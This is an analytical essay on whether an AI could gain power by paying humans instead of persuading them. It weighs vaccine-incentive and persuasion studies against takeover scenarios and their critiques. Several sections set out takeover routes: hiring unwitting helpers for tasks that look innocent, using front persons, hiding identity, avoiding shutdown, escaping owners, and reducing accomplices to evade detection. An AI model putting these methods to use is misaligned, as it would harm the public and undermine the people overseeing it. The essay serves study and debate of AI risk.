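# Could an AI get people to act by paying them instead of persuading them?

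## What payment does that persuasion does not

An AI system with a goal in the physical world will often need people to collect a parcel, sign a lease or be physically present somewhere. The two broad ways to get this help are persuasion and payment. Persuasion gets people to act by changing what they believe or want, while payment leaves their beliefs unchanged and offers them something in exchange for the act.

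Much of the research on AI influence concerns persuasion. If an AI can change people's minds only so far, it might still get them to act by paying them. A courier, for example, doesn't need to share the sender's politics to deliver a package. How much power an AI could gain through contracts, gig work, employment or bribes is a separate question from how well it argues.

*Transactional compliance* means doing what someone asks in return for payment, without any change in one's beliefs or values. The *principal* is the party that pays to have something done, in this case an AI or whoever is directing it. The *hired person* is the human paid to do it. Economists call this person the agent, but computer scientists now use that word for software. An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as posting a job or sending a payment. The principal and the hired person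 may meet through a *gig platform*, a website that matches people who want a task done with those who will do it for a fee.

### Convinced people who do not act

People often don't do things they favor doing, or even things they have decided to do. Psychologists call the first the attitude-behavior gap and the second the intention-behavior gap. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the cross‐section*, cite a figure of 46% for the share of people who intended to be physically active but were not.

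Experiments show that changing people's minds changes their behavior, but by a smaller amount. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) reviewed 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behavior by 0.36. (By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.) The size of the drop varies with the act. In *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, Conner and Norman (2025) report a mild drop across 87 interventions that changed attitudes, from 0.47 to 0.38, and a steep drop in 11 experiments on exercise, from 0.45 to 0.15.

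Persuasion by AI shows a similar split between opinion and action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had language models talk to British adults for about seven minutes and then gave them the chance to sign a real petition with their name and email address. The conversations raised signing substantially, by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions more did not tend to get more signatures; the correlation across 15 combinations of model and instructions was 0.05. Supplying facts about the issue had the largest effect on opinions and the smallest on signing. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, and signing takes little effort.

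The effects of persuasion also fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI beat champion debaters at changing opinions and professional fundraisers at raising money. It added 21 pence to the average donation out of a £1 bonus, against 7 pence for the fundraisers. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation study, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to give. An AI that relied on persuasion would have to get people to act soon after the conversation, or keep talking to them.

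### Paying for the act itself

Payment is made in exchange for an act. As long as the hired person does it once, the payer can ignore what that person thinks of the cause and whether the opinion lasts.

*Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues, 2021) compares payment with persuasion in a Swedish trial on getting a first COVID-19 vaccination. The researchers recruited 8,286 people aged 18 to 49 from a broadly representative online panel and randomly assigned them to a control group or one of five conditions. One group was offered 200 kronor (about $24) for getting vaccinated within 30 days of the vaccine becoming available to them. Three groups each did a different short exercise, or "nudge", meant to persuade them to get vaccinated: listing four people who would benefit, writing down arguments that might convince someone else, or taking a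 quiz on the vaccine's safety and effectiveness. The fifth group did not get the reminders that everyone else got. The researchers then checked national vaccination records instead of relying on participants' own reports.

In the control group, 71.6% got vaccinated in time. The payment raised that share by 4.2 points. The three exercises together raised it by 1.2 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Writing out arguments raised the share who intended to get vaccinated by 2.7 points, but the share who did so by a statistically insignificant 1.3. The payment raised intentions by 3.7 points, slightly less than it raised vaccinations.

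The trial doesn't show that paying $24 would work better than a conversation with a chatbot instructed to persuade, because the survey exercises took only minutes and were far gentler than that. Without the payment, 28% of people would have missed the deadline, and the money got only about one in seven of them to meet it.

The same team ran a longer test of payment the next year, with 5,324 Swedes who could get a booster dose. Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Incentives, Surrogates, and Long-run Vaccination*, report that about $20 raised uptake within 30 days from 32% to 45%. After 22 months the paid group was still 8.6 points ahead, so the money did more than speed up vaccinations that would have happened anyway. Survey answers showed almost none of this effect, and for most of the payment schemes, stated intentions showed no effect at all. The payment worked between intention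 and action, where persuasion loses part of its effect. People who said they meant to get the booster were much more likely to get it when they were offered money.

Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*, found no sign that the payments in the first trial did harm. They went back to participants, asked about their morals and perceptions, and checked whether they had taken an unpaid second dose.

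Payment works less well when people object to the act. In mid-2021 Chang, Jacobson and colleagues, in *Financial Incentives and Other Nudges Do Not Increase COVID-19 Vaccinations*, offered $10 or $50 to unvaccinated members of a health plan under Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans on low incomes. Neither sum raised vaccination overall, and in some subgroups the offer lowered it. Sprengholz, Henkel and Betsch (2022), in *Payments and freedoms*, asked 782 unvaccinated Germans whether they would accept the vaccine for sums up to €10,000. The share saying yes rose significantly only at €3,250 or more. These offers were hypothetical, and the Swedish booster trial gives good reason to distrust such answers. That trial also found that $20 was enough for some hesitant people. Still, the price of getting someone to accept one injection varies enormously, and most of the variation seems to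 reflect how much the person objects.

*Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) draws on meta-analyses covering many kinds of behavior beyond vaccination. It compares interventions by their odds ratio, which is the odds that a person acts after the intervention divided by the odds without it. The last column below shows what each average would mean for a group in which half would have acted anyway.

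| What the intervention targets | Average odds ratio | Share who would act, up from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1.11 | 53% |
| General attitudes | 1.35 | 57% |
| Beliefs | 1.43 | 59% |
| Attitudes to the specific act | 2.09 | 68% |
| Material incentives | 2.47 | 71% |
| Access (making the act easier) | 4.89 | 83% |

Paying people changes what they do much more than giving them facts or changing their general opinions. It works only slightly better than changing how they feel about the specific act, so a persuader who focuses on the act rather than on people's worldview loses less by not paying than the Swedish trial would suggest. The reviewers class the effect of incentives as small, just below their threshold for medium. The averages pool very different studies, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the sizes of the differences. Making the act easy has a much larger effect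 than anything else, which matters for a principal who can both do that and pay.

### When an offer is worth taking

The simplest account of who says yes compares what a person expects to gain with what the job would cost them. They accept if

q × W ≥ c + p × S + m

W is the promised payment and q is the chance of receiving it, so the left side is the expected payment. On the right, c is the cost of the effort, p is the chance of punishment, S is the severity of that punishment in money terms, and m is the moral cost, meaning the smallest sum that would make up for doing something the person thinks is wrong. All of these are the person's own estimates. Neither side has a term for agreement with the principal's aims. Disapproval counts only as part of m, and enough money outweighs it, except for people who would not do the thing at any price.

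Suppose an AI offers someone $25 to collect a parcel. The errand takes an hour, which the person values at $15, and they think there is a 90% chance that they will be paid, so the expected payment is $22.50. The errand carries no risk of punishment or shame, so they give up only the $15 hour, and the offer is worth taking. It stays worth taking unless they think the chance of payment is below 60%.

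Now suppose a crime pays $10,000 and carries a 30% chance of a sentence that the person would pay $200,000 to avoid. The expected cost of punishment is 0.3 × $200,000, or $60,000. The offer therefore falls $50,000 short, even if the money is certain, the work takes no effort and the person has no qualms.

Some people still accept offers like this. The $10,000 would be enough only if the chance of the sentence were 5% or less, or if the person valued avoiding it at no more than about $33,000. People who accept therefore misjudge the risk or weigh it differently. They may never have thought about arrest, or they may need cash this week and discount a prison term a year away. Some evidence suggests that threatened penalties influence people less than the formula implies. Albarracín and colleagues found that legal and administrative sanctions had a negligible effect on average, although programs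 built on deterrence did somewhat better. That average includes measures like vaccine mandates, so it applies only loosely to serious crime.

A principal who can make the same offer to thousands of people needs only a few to accept, even if most refuse. But those who accept will tend to be people who judge risk badly or have little to lose, and they may not be good choices for careful work.

Persuasion can still help by reducing the terms on the right. Someone who comes to believe that a job is harmless assigns a lower value to m. An offer of money can also increase those terms. Campos-Mercade and colleagues note that before the Swedish trial, many critics argued that paying people to get vaccinated would signal that the vaccine was dangerous. That fear proved wrong in Sweden, where the payment was $24. But if a stranger offered $500 to carry a sealed envelope across town, many people would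 wonder what was in it.

### What the hired person must still believe

Payment requires less belief than persuasion does, but the hired person still has to believe that the money will come. In the Swedish trials the promise came from researchers, and Campos-Mercade and colleagues caution that people might respond differently to another payer if they trusted the promise less. An unknown account run by software starts out less trusted than a university. The usual remedy is *escrow*, in which a third party holds the payment and releases it when the principal accepts the work. The hired person then has to trust the third party instead, and has to hope for a fair decision about whether the work is done.

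People hired for a task also have to believe its description. They use it to judge the effort, the risk and whether the task is wrong, so a false description can get them to accept a job they would refuse if they knew the truth. A delivery looks the same to the courier whether the box holds books or something illegal. A hired person who does not know the task's larger purpose is an *unwitting helper*.

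Banks and similar firms have a duty to run *know-your-customer checks* on the payer, to establish who the customer is and who really controls the account. An AI has no legal identity of its own, so it would need a company or a *front person*, someone who lends their legal identity to a principal that cannot or will not use its own.

Someone who accepts an offer of payment has only promised to act. The Swedish researchers could check each vaccination in an official record before they paid, but few jobs are so easy to verify. Economists use the term *principal-agent problem* for the difficulty of getting a hired person to do what was agreed when their interests differ from the employer's and their effort is hard to see.

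There are three kinds of view about how much an AI could achieve with money. Some people think an AI with a large budget could get most of what it needs by hiring people, whatever the public thinks of it. Others think payment would secure only limited compliance, because hired people cut corners, refuse, raise their price or tell others about the work. A third group thinks an AI's lawful buying, selling and hiring would matter more than any crime it could pay someone to commit.

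## The view that money is enough

Some people think an AI could gain power by hiring humans, since people already regularly do things for strangers on the internet for money. They are usually responding to the objection that software on a server has no body, so it can do little physical harm unless people choose to help.

Most writers who take this view expect an AI far more capable than humans to be extremely dangerous. None of them relies on payment alone, and several say much more about deception and hacking than about payment.

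### How much the writers rely on payment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave one of the best-known versions of this view in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task. It orders biological materials from an online laboratory, then "bribes/persuades" someone who doesn't know an AGI is involved to mix them. The mixture becomes a microscopic factory that builds further machines, and from then on the AI needs no human help. Yudkowsky treats bribery and persuasion as interchangeable, since either would do for one small job. The essay also lists paying someone among several dangerous abilities, alongside hacking enough computers to build a smarter AI and treating people as "manipulable machinery". Nearly all the AI's power in this story comes from the technology,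 because the helper's work achieves nothing if the microscopic factory is impossible.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, assumes only that an AI can do whatever a person working remotely can do, not that it is smarter than people. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky assumes 10^30 operations for training and 10^14 per second for running one copy. The computing power used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough to run some 300 million copies for a year. That many copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

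In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs recruit human allies through "manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, genuine promises" of good treatment once the AIs are in charge; he does not list wages. Money comes in after recruitment, when the AIs give their allies valuable inventions and instructions for getting rich, and the allies rent servers and buy property in their own names. In a footnote, Karnofsky adds that an AI could make deals directly by signing a contract digitally and wiring the funds. He still defended the broader claim a year later, in Wiblin and Harris's interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023).

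Karnofsky's essay also summarizes the argument of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). In this summary, Bostrom imagines an AI with six extraordinary abilities: improving AI, hacking, manipulating people, making money, planning and developing weapons. Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), a loose popular adaptation of the book, explains the danger through manipulation and hacking. It never mentions hiring, but it argues that money would be easy to get. Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, became a multibillionaire after posting a design to an internet forum, and Alexander treats that fortune as a minimum for what a superintelligent programmer could achieve.

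Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares, the institute's president, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they expect an AI to start by paying people or blackmailing them with stolen secrets. Later it could hack critical infrastructure and take control of robots. As evidence that this is more than speculation, they cite Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on X that asked for money to rent a server and ended up with more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. But the money came as donations, which Truth Terminal raised by appealing to an audience, and that is closer to persuasion than to trade.

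### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets the argument out as a list. Assembled from their separate remarks, the strongest version has five premises.

1. **An AI can earn money.** Karnofsky imagines AIs with the skills of scientists, software engineers and financial traders, who are among the best-paid people in the world. They could spend their earnings on computing power, run more copies of themselves and earn more.
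2. **The money can buy ordinary labor.** An AI that can write emails, sign documents and transfer funds can hire the same people as any company. Karnofsky points out that customers can rent server time without showing up in person. Where a seller insists on a human customer, an ally can sign.
3. **Hired people rarely ask what their employer ultimately wants.** Yudkowsky's helper doesn't know that an AI is involved at all. Karnofsky thinks an AI's whole operation might look like a group of people renting servers to trade on financial markets.
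4. **Large projects divide into tasks that look innocent.** One person rents a building, another installs equipment and a third accepts deliveries. None of them sees enough to object.
5. **Enough of these tasks add up to decisive capability.** The AI ends up able to get what it wants even if governments try to stop it.

If all five are true, an AI could gain decisive power without changing anyone's mind about anything important.

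Holders of the view think a limit on persuasion would offer no protection. A person who thinks a job is harmless and legal has no moral objection to overcome and expects no punishment, so the pay only has to be worth the effort. On this view, people who could not be persuaded by any chatbot to do something political would still collect a parcel for $25.

The hired person still has to believe that the pay will come and that the job is what it seems to be. But every employer has to convince people of this, and most do it with a short advertisement. A limit on persuasion strict enough to stop an AI from doing the same would also prevent ordinary hiring.

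Most of these writers don't believe there is a low limit on what persuasion can achieve. Alexander even speculates, while admitting it sounds silly, that a pattern of sounds could put listeners into a hypnotic state. They see payment as a fallback that would work even if they were wrong about manipulation.

The argument depends most on the fifth premise. Companies already earn money online, hire strangers and divide up work without explaining their strategy to everyone involved. Some employ hundreds of thousands of people, and they still can't overpower a government. In each of these accounts, the AI needs hired people only temporarily, and something else has to turn their work into decisive power. For Yudkowsky it is a new technology. For Karnofsky it is an enormous population of AIs that designs weapons and builds military robots.

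The view is more modest than it first appears, because it assumes the AI needs only limited human help. It also depends on how good the AI's inventions are. An AI that could not invent substitutes for human labor would have to buy far more of it, including work that is plainly harmful. It would then be much harder to divide the project into tasks that look innocent.

The argument also works only if all five premises are true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together a chance of 0.8^5, or about 33%.

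### A poll on the separate steps

In 2023 a blogger ran a series of Twitter polls to find out where people stop accepting this argument. Respondents had to imagine a hostile superintelligence loose on the internet, much faster than humans and able to copy itself. To make the scenario harder for the AI, the blogger ruled out self-improvement, mind control and fundamentally new technology. The resulting ten-step plan relied on payment more than any of the accounts above. The AI would get money, pay people (or win them over in other ways), use them to accomplish things, stop rival superintelligences from existing, accumulate power, repeat as needed, avoid being shut down, have its people take control, automate infrastructure and finally kill everyone.

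Respondents judged whether each step would work, assuming the earlier steps had worked. Very few doubted that the AI could make money, and even fewer doubted that it could hire people. The blogger expected the main disagreement to be over whether the AI could stop rivals. On that step, 43.7% thought it would probably succeed and 48.6% thought it would probably fail. On the plan as a whole, 34.1% favored the AI, 49.1% did not, and the rest chose only to see the results.

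The blogger also thought that stopping rivals was the most important step, because other superintelligences could fight back. They could also compete for the same workers, suppliers and officials, which would make it harder for any one AI to buy its way to power. In response to a similar objection, Karnofsky says that a balance of power among AIs would not protect humans if the AIs cooperated.

The answers aren't reliable estimates for each step, because multiplied together they imply a far lower chance of success than respondents gave the plan as a whole. Roughly the same 30% seem to have rejected each of the last five steps. About a third doubted that the AI could kill everyone even after it had taken control of the world and automated everything it needed, which suggests that they were rejecting the scenario rather than judging the step. The respondents were also self-selected readers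 of one blogger. Still, they found it easier to believe that an AI could hire people than that it could use its money and employees to gain control.

### Hired people who let the AI down

One objection is that hired people are unreliable. They take the money and do a poor job, or they don't turn up. People who think money is enough answer that an AI could make many deals at once and still succeed if some of them failed.

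Suppose a project has 20 tasks that must all succeed, and each hired person has a 60% chance of doing the job properly. With one person per task, the project succeeds with probability 0.6^20, or about 1 in 27,000. If the AI hires five people for every task, a task fails only when all five do, which happens about 1% of the time. Paying five times the wages therefore raises the project's chance of success to about 81%.

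The calculation assumes that the failures are independent, that the AI can recognize good work and that a failed attempt does no damage. Hiring five people doesn't help if a bank freezes the account that was going to pay all of them. Each additional person might also go to the police, so hiring more people to guard against laziness makes exposure more likely.

Another answer is that an AI could supervise people better than a human employer can. A human manager has one body and a limited working day, but an AI could assign a copy of itself to each person it hires. The blogger who ran the polls imagined thousands of copies of the boss managing an otherwise normal organization. Companies and governments already get a lot done with unreliable people and much less supervision, so on this view an AI should do at least as well.

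But rich and ambitious humans don't take over the world by hiring people, which is strange if hiring is such a good route to power. The blogger also found this puzzling, and suggested that humans lack the skill and time, struggle to coordinate, fear retaliation and mostly don't want to take over. A fast AI that could copy itself would avoid some of these limits, though not obviously the threat of retaliation, and nobody knows how much of the world's stability depends on each factor. One reader commented that a theory has a major gap if it can't explain why humans don't already do this.

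People who hold this view disagree about whether the AI would have to hide. The blogger thought it would not, because by the time people noticed, many companies would be earning money from the AI and would argue against shutting it down, and a system running in many places would be hard to switch off anyway. Karnofsky thinks that if AIs were obviously trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. In his scenario, the AIs therefore need property that officially belongs to humans before they do anything openly hostile. At that stage, they would depend most on hired people and allies, and a single report to the authorities could do them the most harm.

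## The view that payment buys only limited compliance

People who doubt that an AI could buy its way to power usually accept that payment works well for tasks that are cheap, legal and easy to check, such as delivering a package. But they think seizing power would take many tasks that are not, such as getting a guard to leave a door open or an inspector to approve something dangerous.

The writers closest to this view discuss AI and power in general, and none makes a full case about payment. A full case would have to combine their points with the economics of crime, which treats offenders as people who weigh gains against risks.

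### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect people and organizations to stay in control of it. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they divide intelligence into capability, which is roughly how well a system performs a task, and power, which is roughly how much it can change in the world. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that capability brings power, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't, as the commentary *Existential and/or Normal Technology* explains. They look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation.

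*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so the AI can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, an AI that became ten times better at mathematics would still need to satisfy a bank's rules for opening an account.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The finding that an AI beat professional fundraisers at getting people to give away part of a bonus is mild evidence against this prediction. But even if the prediction is right, it doesn't cover payment, which works by making the act serve the person's interests.

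Katja Grace makes a similar distinction in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), arguing that power depends on money, allies, social standing and a reputation for being trustworthy as well as intelligence, and that an AI might have little of any of these other resources. Grace cites rough estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate. On this account, Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate. But money can get people to collaborate even if they don't recognize the payer's authority, so Patel's argument doesn't establish how much payment could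 achieve without that authority.

The fear of AI takeover relies on the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all find power useful. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that none of the leading defenses of this thesis establishes a version strong enough to show that AIs would try to disempower humanity. His argument concerns what an AI would want rather than what it could buy, but the two are connected because an AI with only a mild interest in power would be easier to deter by making power harder to gain.

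*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, by Adam Bales, comes closest to discussing payment. An AI could become wealthy and employ people to do what it wants, which Bales thinks might leave their daily lives intact or even improve them. Force would be riskier because people would retaliate, perhaps by trying to shut the AI down, and they would use the AI systems they still controlled to do it. An AI might therefore prefer peaceful trade. Bales doesn't discuss hired violence, but if investigators traced an attack to the AI that paid for it, the AI could expect the same retaliation as if it had attacked directly.

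### How the costs build up

Dangerous acts cost more because the hired person risks prison and may think the act is wrong. The earlier condition for accepting an offer can be rearranged to give the lowest wage a person would take:

W = (c + p × S + m) / q

As before, q is the chance that the money arrives, and the brackets hold the costs of effort, punishment and conscience. If the person is 90% sure of the money, the earlier $15 errand costs the AI about $17, and the earlier crime, with its expected punishment of $60,000, costs about $67,000. If the person is only 50% sure, the errand costs $30 and the crime $120,000. The same loss of trust therefore adds about $13 to the price of the errand and about $53,000 to the price of the crime. People also have the most reason to distrust illegal offers from strangers.

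These prices don't account for moral objections. The survey of unvaccinated Germans suggested that objections can make it expensive to pay people to do even something legal, and many people would presumably want far more money to hurt someone than to accept an injection.

The risk of cheating also raises the cost. An ordinary employer can sue people, dismiss them or refuse them a reference, and a criminal employer can threaten them. An AI that hires someone for a crime while hiding its identity can't go to court, and it can make threats in person only by hiring someone else, who might also cheat. If it pays in advance, the hired person can keep the money and do nothing. If it pays afterward, the hired person has to trust an anonymous stranger, which lowers q and raises the price. Lawful escrow services solve this problem for legal work such as translation, but they won't hold the fee for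 a crime such as burglary.

Checking the work is harder too. A photograph can show that a parcel has arrived, but it is much harder to show that a middleman passed a bribe to an official instead of keeping it.

Each person who knows about the crime can also go to the police, sell the story or demand more money to stay silent. The economist Peter Reuter studied illegal gambling and loansharking in New York and argued in *Disorganized Crime* (1983) that such businesses tend to stay small partly because they can't enforce contracts in court and any employee might inform on them. Mexico's drug cartels have grown much larger, but they control territory and kill people who cheat or inform, which would be hard for an AI that had to stay hidden.

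An AI's payment works only if someone accepts it, and it usually passes through a bank, a payment company or a gig platform first. Any of these can stop the AI's plan without understanding it. For example, a bank can freeze an account because it can't establish who owns it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that a long chain of events separates an AI's capabilities from its effects on society, which gives people many places to intervene.

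This last step is the least certain. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the limits on AI power "are (and should be) external" to the systems, which is partly a description and partly a recommendation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say that institutions need serious reform and that society's resilience is the most neglected defense against AI risks. A bank that checks its customers badly, for example, would do little to stop an AI from paying people.

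Grace's comparison with corporations suggests why the limits of paid compliance might matter. She takes the standard argument that AI will destroy humanity and replaces "AI" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, can do far more than any individual and often want things that are bad for other people, yet few people expect them to end the world. She suggests this may be because corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in somewhat. An AI that acts through hired people would face some of the same restraint, unlike one that acts through robots.

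### A strong form and a weak form

In the strong form of this view, no amount of money would get an AI the dangerous help it needs. In the weak form, money would buy some of that help, but the cost and the risk of exposure would rise faster than the capability gained.

The strong form is hard to defend because it has to hold for everyone the AI could contact. Most people might refuse to commit murder at any price, but contract killers, corrupt judges and spies who sell secrets exist, and some work for surprisingly little.

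The history of the East India Company counts against a more careful version of this view, which concedes that money can buy individual crimes but holds that it can't buy power over a country. The company, a trading business, came to rule much of India with an army made up mostly of hired Indian soldiers, few of whom could have had much loyalty to its shareholders in London. But it also had a royal charter, its own courts and the ability to punish deserters. Its example shows that paid help can lead to political power, but not that a hidden employer with no legal standing could gain such power.

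The weak form is consistent with these examples because it allows for some successful crimes. Suppose each knowing accomplice adds equally to what a plot can do and has a 2% chance of exposing it. With 50 accomplices, one more adds about 2% to the plot's strength and cuts its chance of staying secret by about 2%. After that, each new recruit hurts the plot more than they help it on average, even before counting wages.

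The 2% figure is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. If the chance were 0.1%, the turning point would come at about 1,000 accomplices. A plot that needs five people might never reach it. A project the size of the Manhattan Project, which Grace notes took a hundred thousand people several years, would go far past it if all of them knew the purpose. But most of those workers didn't know they were building an atomic bomb, and they worked for a government that could guard its sites and imprison people who talked.

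The weak form therefore applies mainly to plans that need many knowing accomplices. It also assumes that the AI gains a little with each recruit and has something to lose. An AI that expected its developers to shut it down next week might accept a 5% chance of success, because it would lose little by failing.

An AI with other options would have more reason to hold back. Joe Carlsmith argues in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* that the classic case for AI risk relies on assuming that AIs could take over very easily and in many ways. Without that assumption, an AI's choice about whether to try becomes much more complicated. Grace similarly argues that taking over the universe would help with almost any goal if it took no effort, but it takes so much that the idea is laughable for nearly every human goal. An AI might need less effort, but how much less is an empirical question.

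According to Bales, an AI gains from controlling people only if it is strong enough to control them but weak enough that their labor is still useful, a range Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. An AI can hire people without being that strong, but it still has to need their labor. For example, it pays a burglar because it can't get into the building by itself. As robots improve, fewer jobs would need a hired person, and the costs of hiring would protect people less. The weak form is a claim about the period before that happens, and nobody knows how long it will last.

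### An employer without human limits

The main reply to the weak form is that its evidence comes from human criminals, who get impatient and have time for only a few deals at once. An AI that could copy itself might have neither limit. A reader of Patel's post replied that thousands of such copies could pursue a shared goal in ways people would struggle to prevent or even notice. The technology publisher O'Reilly makes a related criticism of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, saying it only touches on the risks of AI acting at greater volume and speed than was ever possible before.

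Grace accepts that the combined capability of AIs could be decisive. All the AIs in the world probably couldn't take over if together they were only slightly more capable than John von Neumann, a brilliant 20th-century mathematician, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million modern civilizations.

Some of the costs would fall. An AI could give someone small, legal jobs for months before offering a risky one, and learn whether they do the work and keep quiet. It could build a record of paying on time, which would raise q. It would also need fewer accomplices. A human conspiracy has planners, bookkeepers and go-betweens, all of whom know a great deal and could talk. An AI could give those roles to copies of itself and hire people only for the physical work. This may be the strongest part of the reply, because it reduces the number of people who understand the plan without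 requiring anyone to be more loyal.

Other deterrents would stay the same. The number of conversations an employer can hold at once doesn't affect how long courts send a burglar to prison or how wrong the job feels to the burglar.

Searching widely for accomplices would also lead to more reports to the police. Suppose one person in 1,000 would accept an illegal offer, and one in 100 of those who refuse would report it. The AI could send 1,000 offers in a few minutes and find one accomplice, but about ten people would contact the police. Recruiting 20 accomplices this way would produce about 200 reports. Using a different false identity for each offer might stop investigators from connecting the offers. But copies of one system might write similar messages and make similar mistakes, so a single discovery would expose many deals.

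Banks and police would also have AI. Grace argues that an AI should be compared with people who use the best available tools, not people working alone. Software that can manage 10,000 payments can also search them for a pattern. Whether scale helps the AI more than the people looking for it depends on which side has better systems and more computing power, and on whether banks and platforms share what they find.

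An AI with unlimited patience might also decide that crime isn't worth the trouble. If illegal help is expensive and likely to provoke retaliation, while legal help is cheap and attracts no attention, the weak form of this view gives the AI a reason to buy as much legal help as it can.

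## The views that lawful trade matters most

Some writers expect that an AI with money would get most of what it wanted legally, by openly buying computing power, hiring staff and paying for advice, as companies do. They disagree about whether this would be good for people. Some think trade would give AIs a reason to keep the peace, while others think people could lose control of their economies and governments through ordinary transactions.

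### Why an AI might prefer a job to a coup

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett (2024) discusses AIs that have goals of their own but are too weak to take over the world. Their owners can modify them or shut them down at any time, which gives the AIs reason to hide their goals or try to escape. Barnett proposes letting them own property, sign contracts and bring lawsuits. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips, the field's stock example of a pointless goal, could then earn money and spend it on paperclips.

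An AI that earns money to get paperclips would put that income at risk by stealing or using violence, because people could deactivate it and it would get no more paperclips. Barnett has also argued that even planning a coup is dangerous, because the plan might be discovered early, and each ally the AI recruits makes that more likely. An exceptionally capable AI could get more of what it wants by charging more for its work.

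In the comments on *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a critic replied that an AI would want to break the rules wherever people drew the line. Barnett answered by citing the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational parties go to war because bargaining fails, not merely because they want different things.

The critic responded that if owning property gets an AI more paperclips, owning property and secretly committing crimes might get it even more. The critic imagined an AI that could double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, with a 40% chance of getting caught. Even if it lost everything when caught, it would end up with 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 times its original wealth on average. The threat of losing its property would deter this AI only if the chance of getting caught were above 50%.

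The critic thought bargaining wouldn't solve this, because it would mean paying the AI not to start a pandemic, and the AI could later demand more. Barnett's argument is therefore more convincing for open conflict than for crimes an AI could hide.

### The payoffs of war and trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make a similar case with game theory. They treat humans and AIs as two players, each with some chance of winning a war. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently, which for humans includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. The table combines the paper's payoffs for one side; the other side's payoffs are the same.

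| What one side does | If the other side attacks | If the other side is peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Leaves the other side alone | 0 | 3,000 |
| Trades | 0 | 3 per deal |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking gets it 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side doesn't. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by leaving each other alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A peace treaty wouldn't solve it, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce the treaty.

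Courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. Each side gains only 3 from each deal, but they can keep making deals, whereas a war happens only once. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking.

Peace still isn't certain, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too, which gets it a payoff of 1,000 instead of 0. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest giving AIs rights early, while people can still control them, to show that people intend to trade.

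The result also depends on how long trade is likely to last. Salib and Goldstein ignore this in their simple model, and say that valuing future gains less would generally just increase the number of deals needed. But if trade is likely enough to end, no number of deals is enough. Suppose there is a chance d that trade ends after each deal. The expected total is 3/d, which is more than 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%. At one deal a day, that is about a 20% chance per year that trade ends. An AI that thought lawmakers were more likely than that to cancel its rights would gain more by attacking a peaceful opponent. The payoffs are invented, so the 20% isn't an estimate, but the calculation shows that the rights have to look permanent.

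Research on human conflicts gives the argument some support. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomized trial in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. But these studies concern people and countries with broadly similar abilities, and neither side could replace the other's workers with machines.

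### When one side no longer needs the other

Salib and Goldstein accept that the incentive to trade could disappear if people had nothing useful to sell. They think this might take a long time because of *comparative advantage*, which means being able to do a job while giving up less than someone else would. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, giving up $500 in earnings. An accountant takes an hour and charges $300. The lawyer saves $200 by hiring the accountant, even though she could do the job faster herself.

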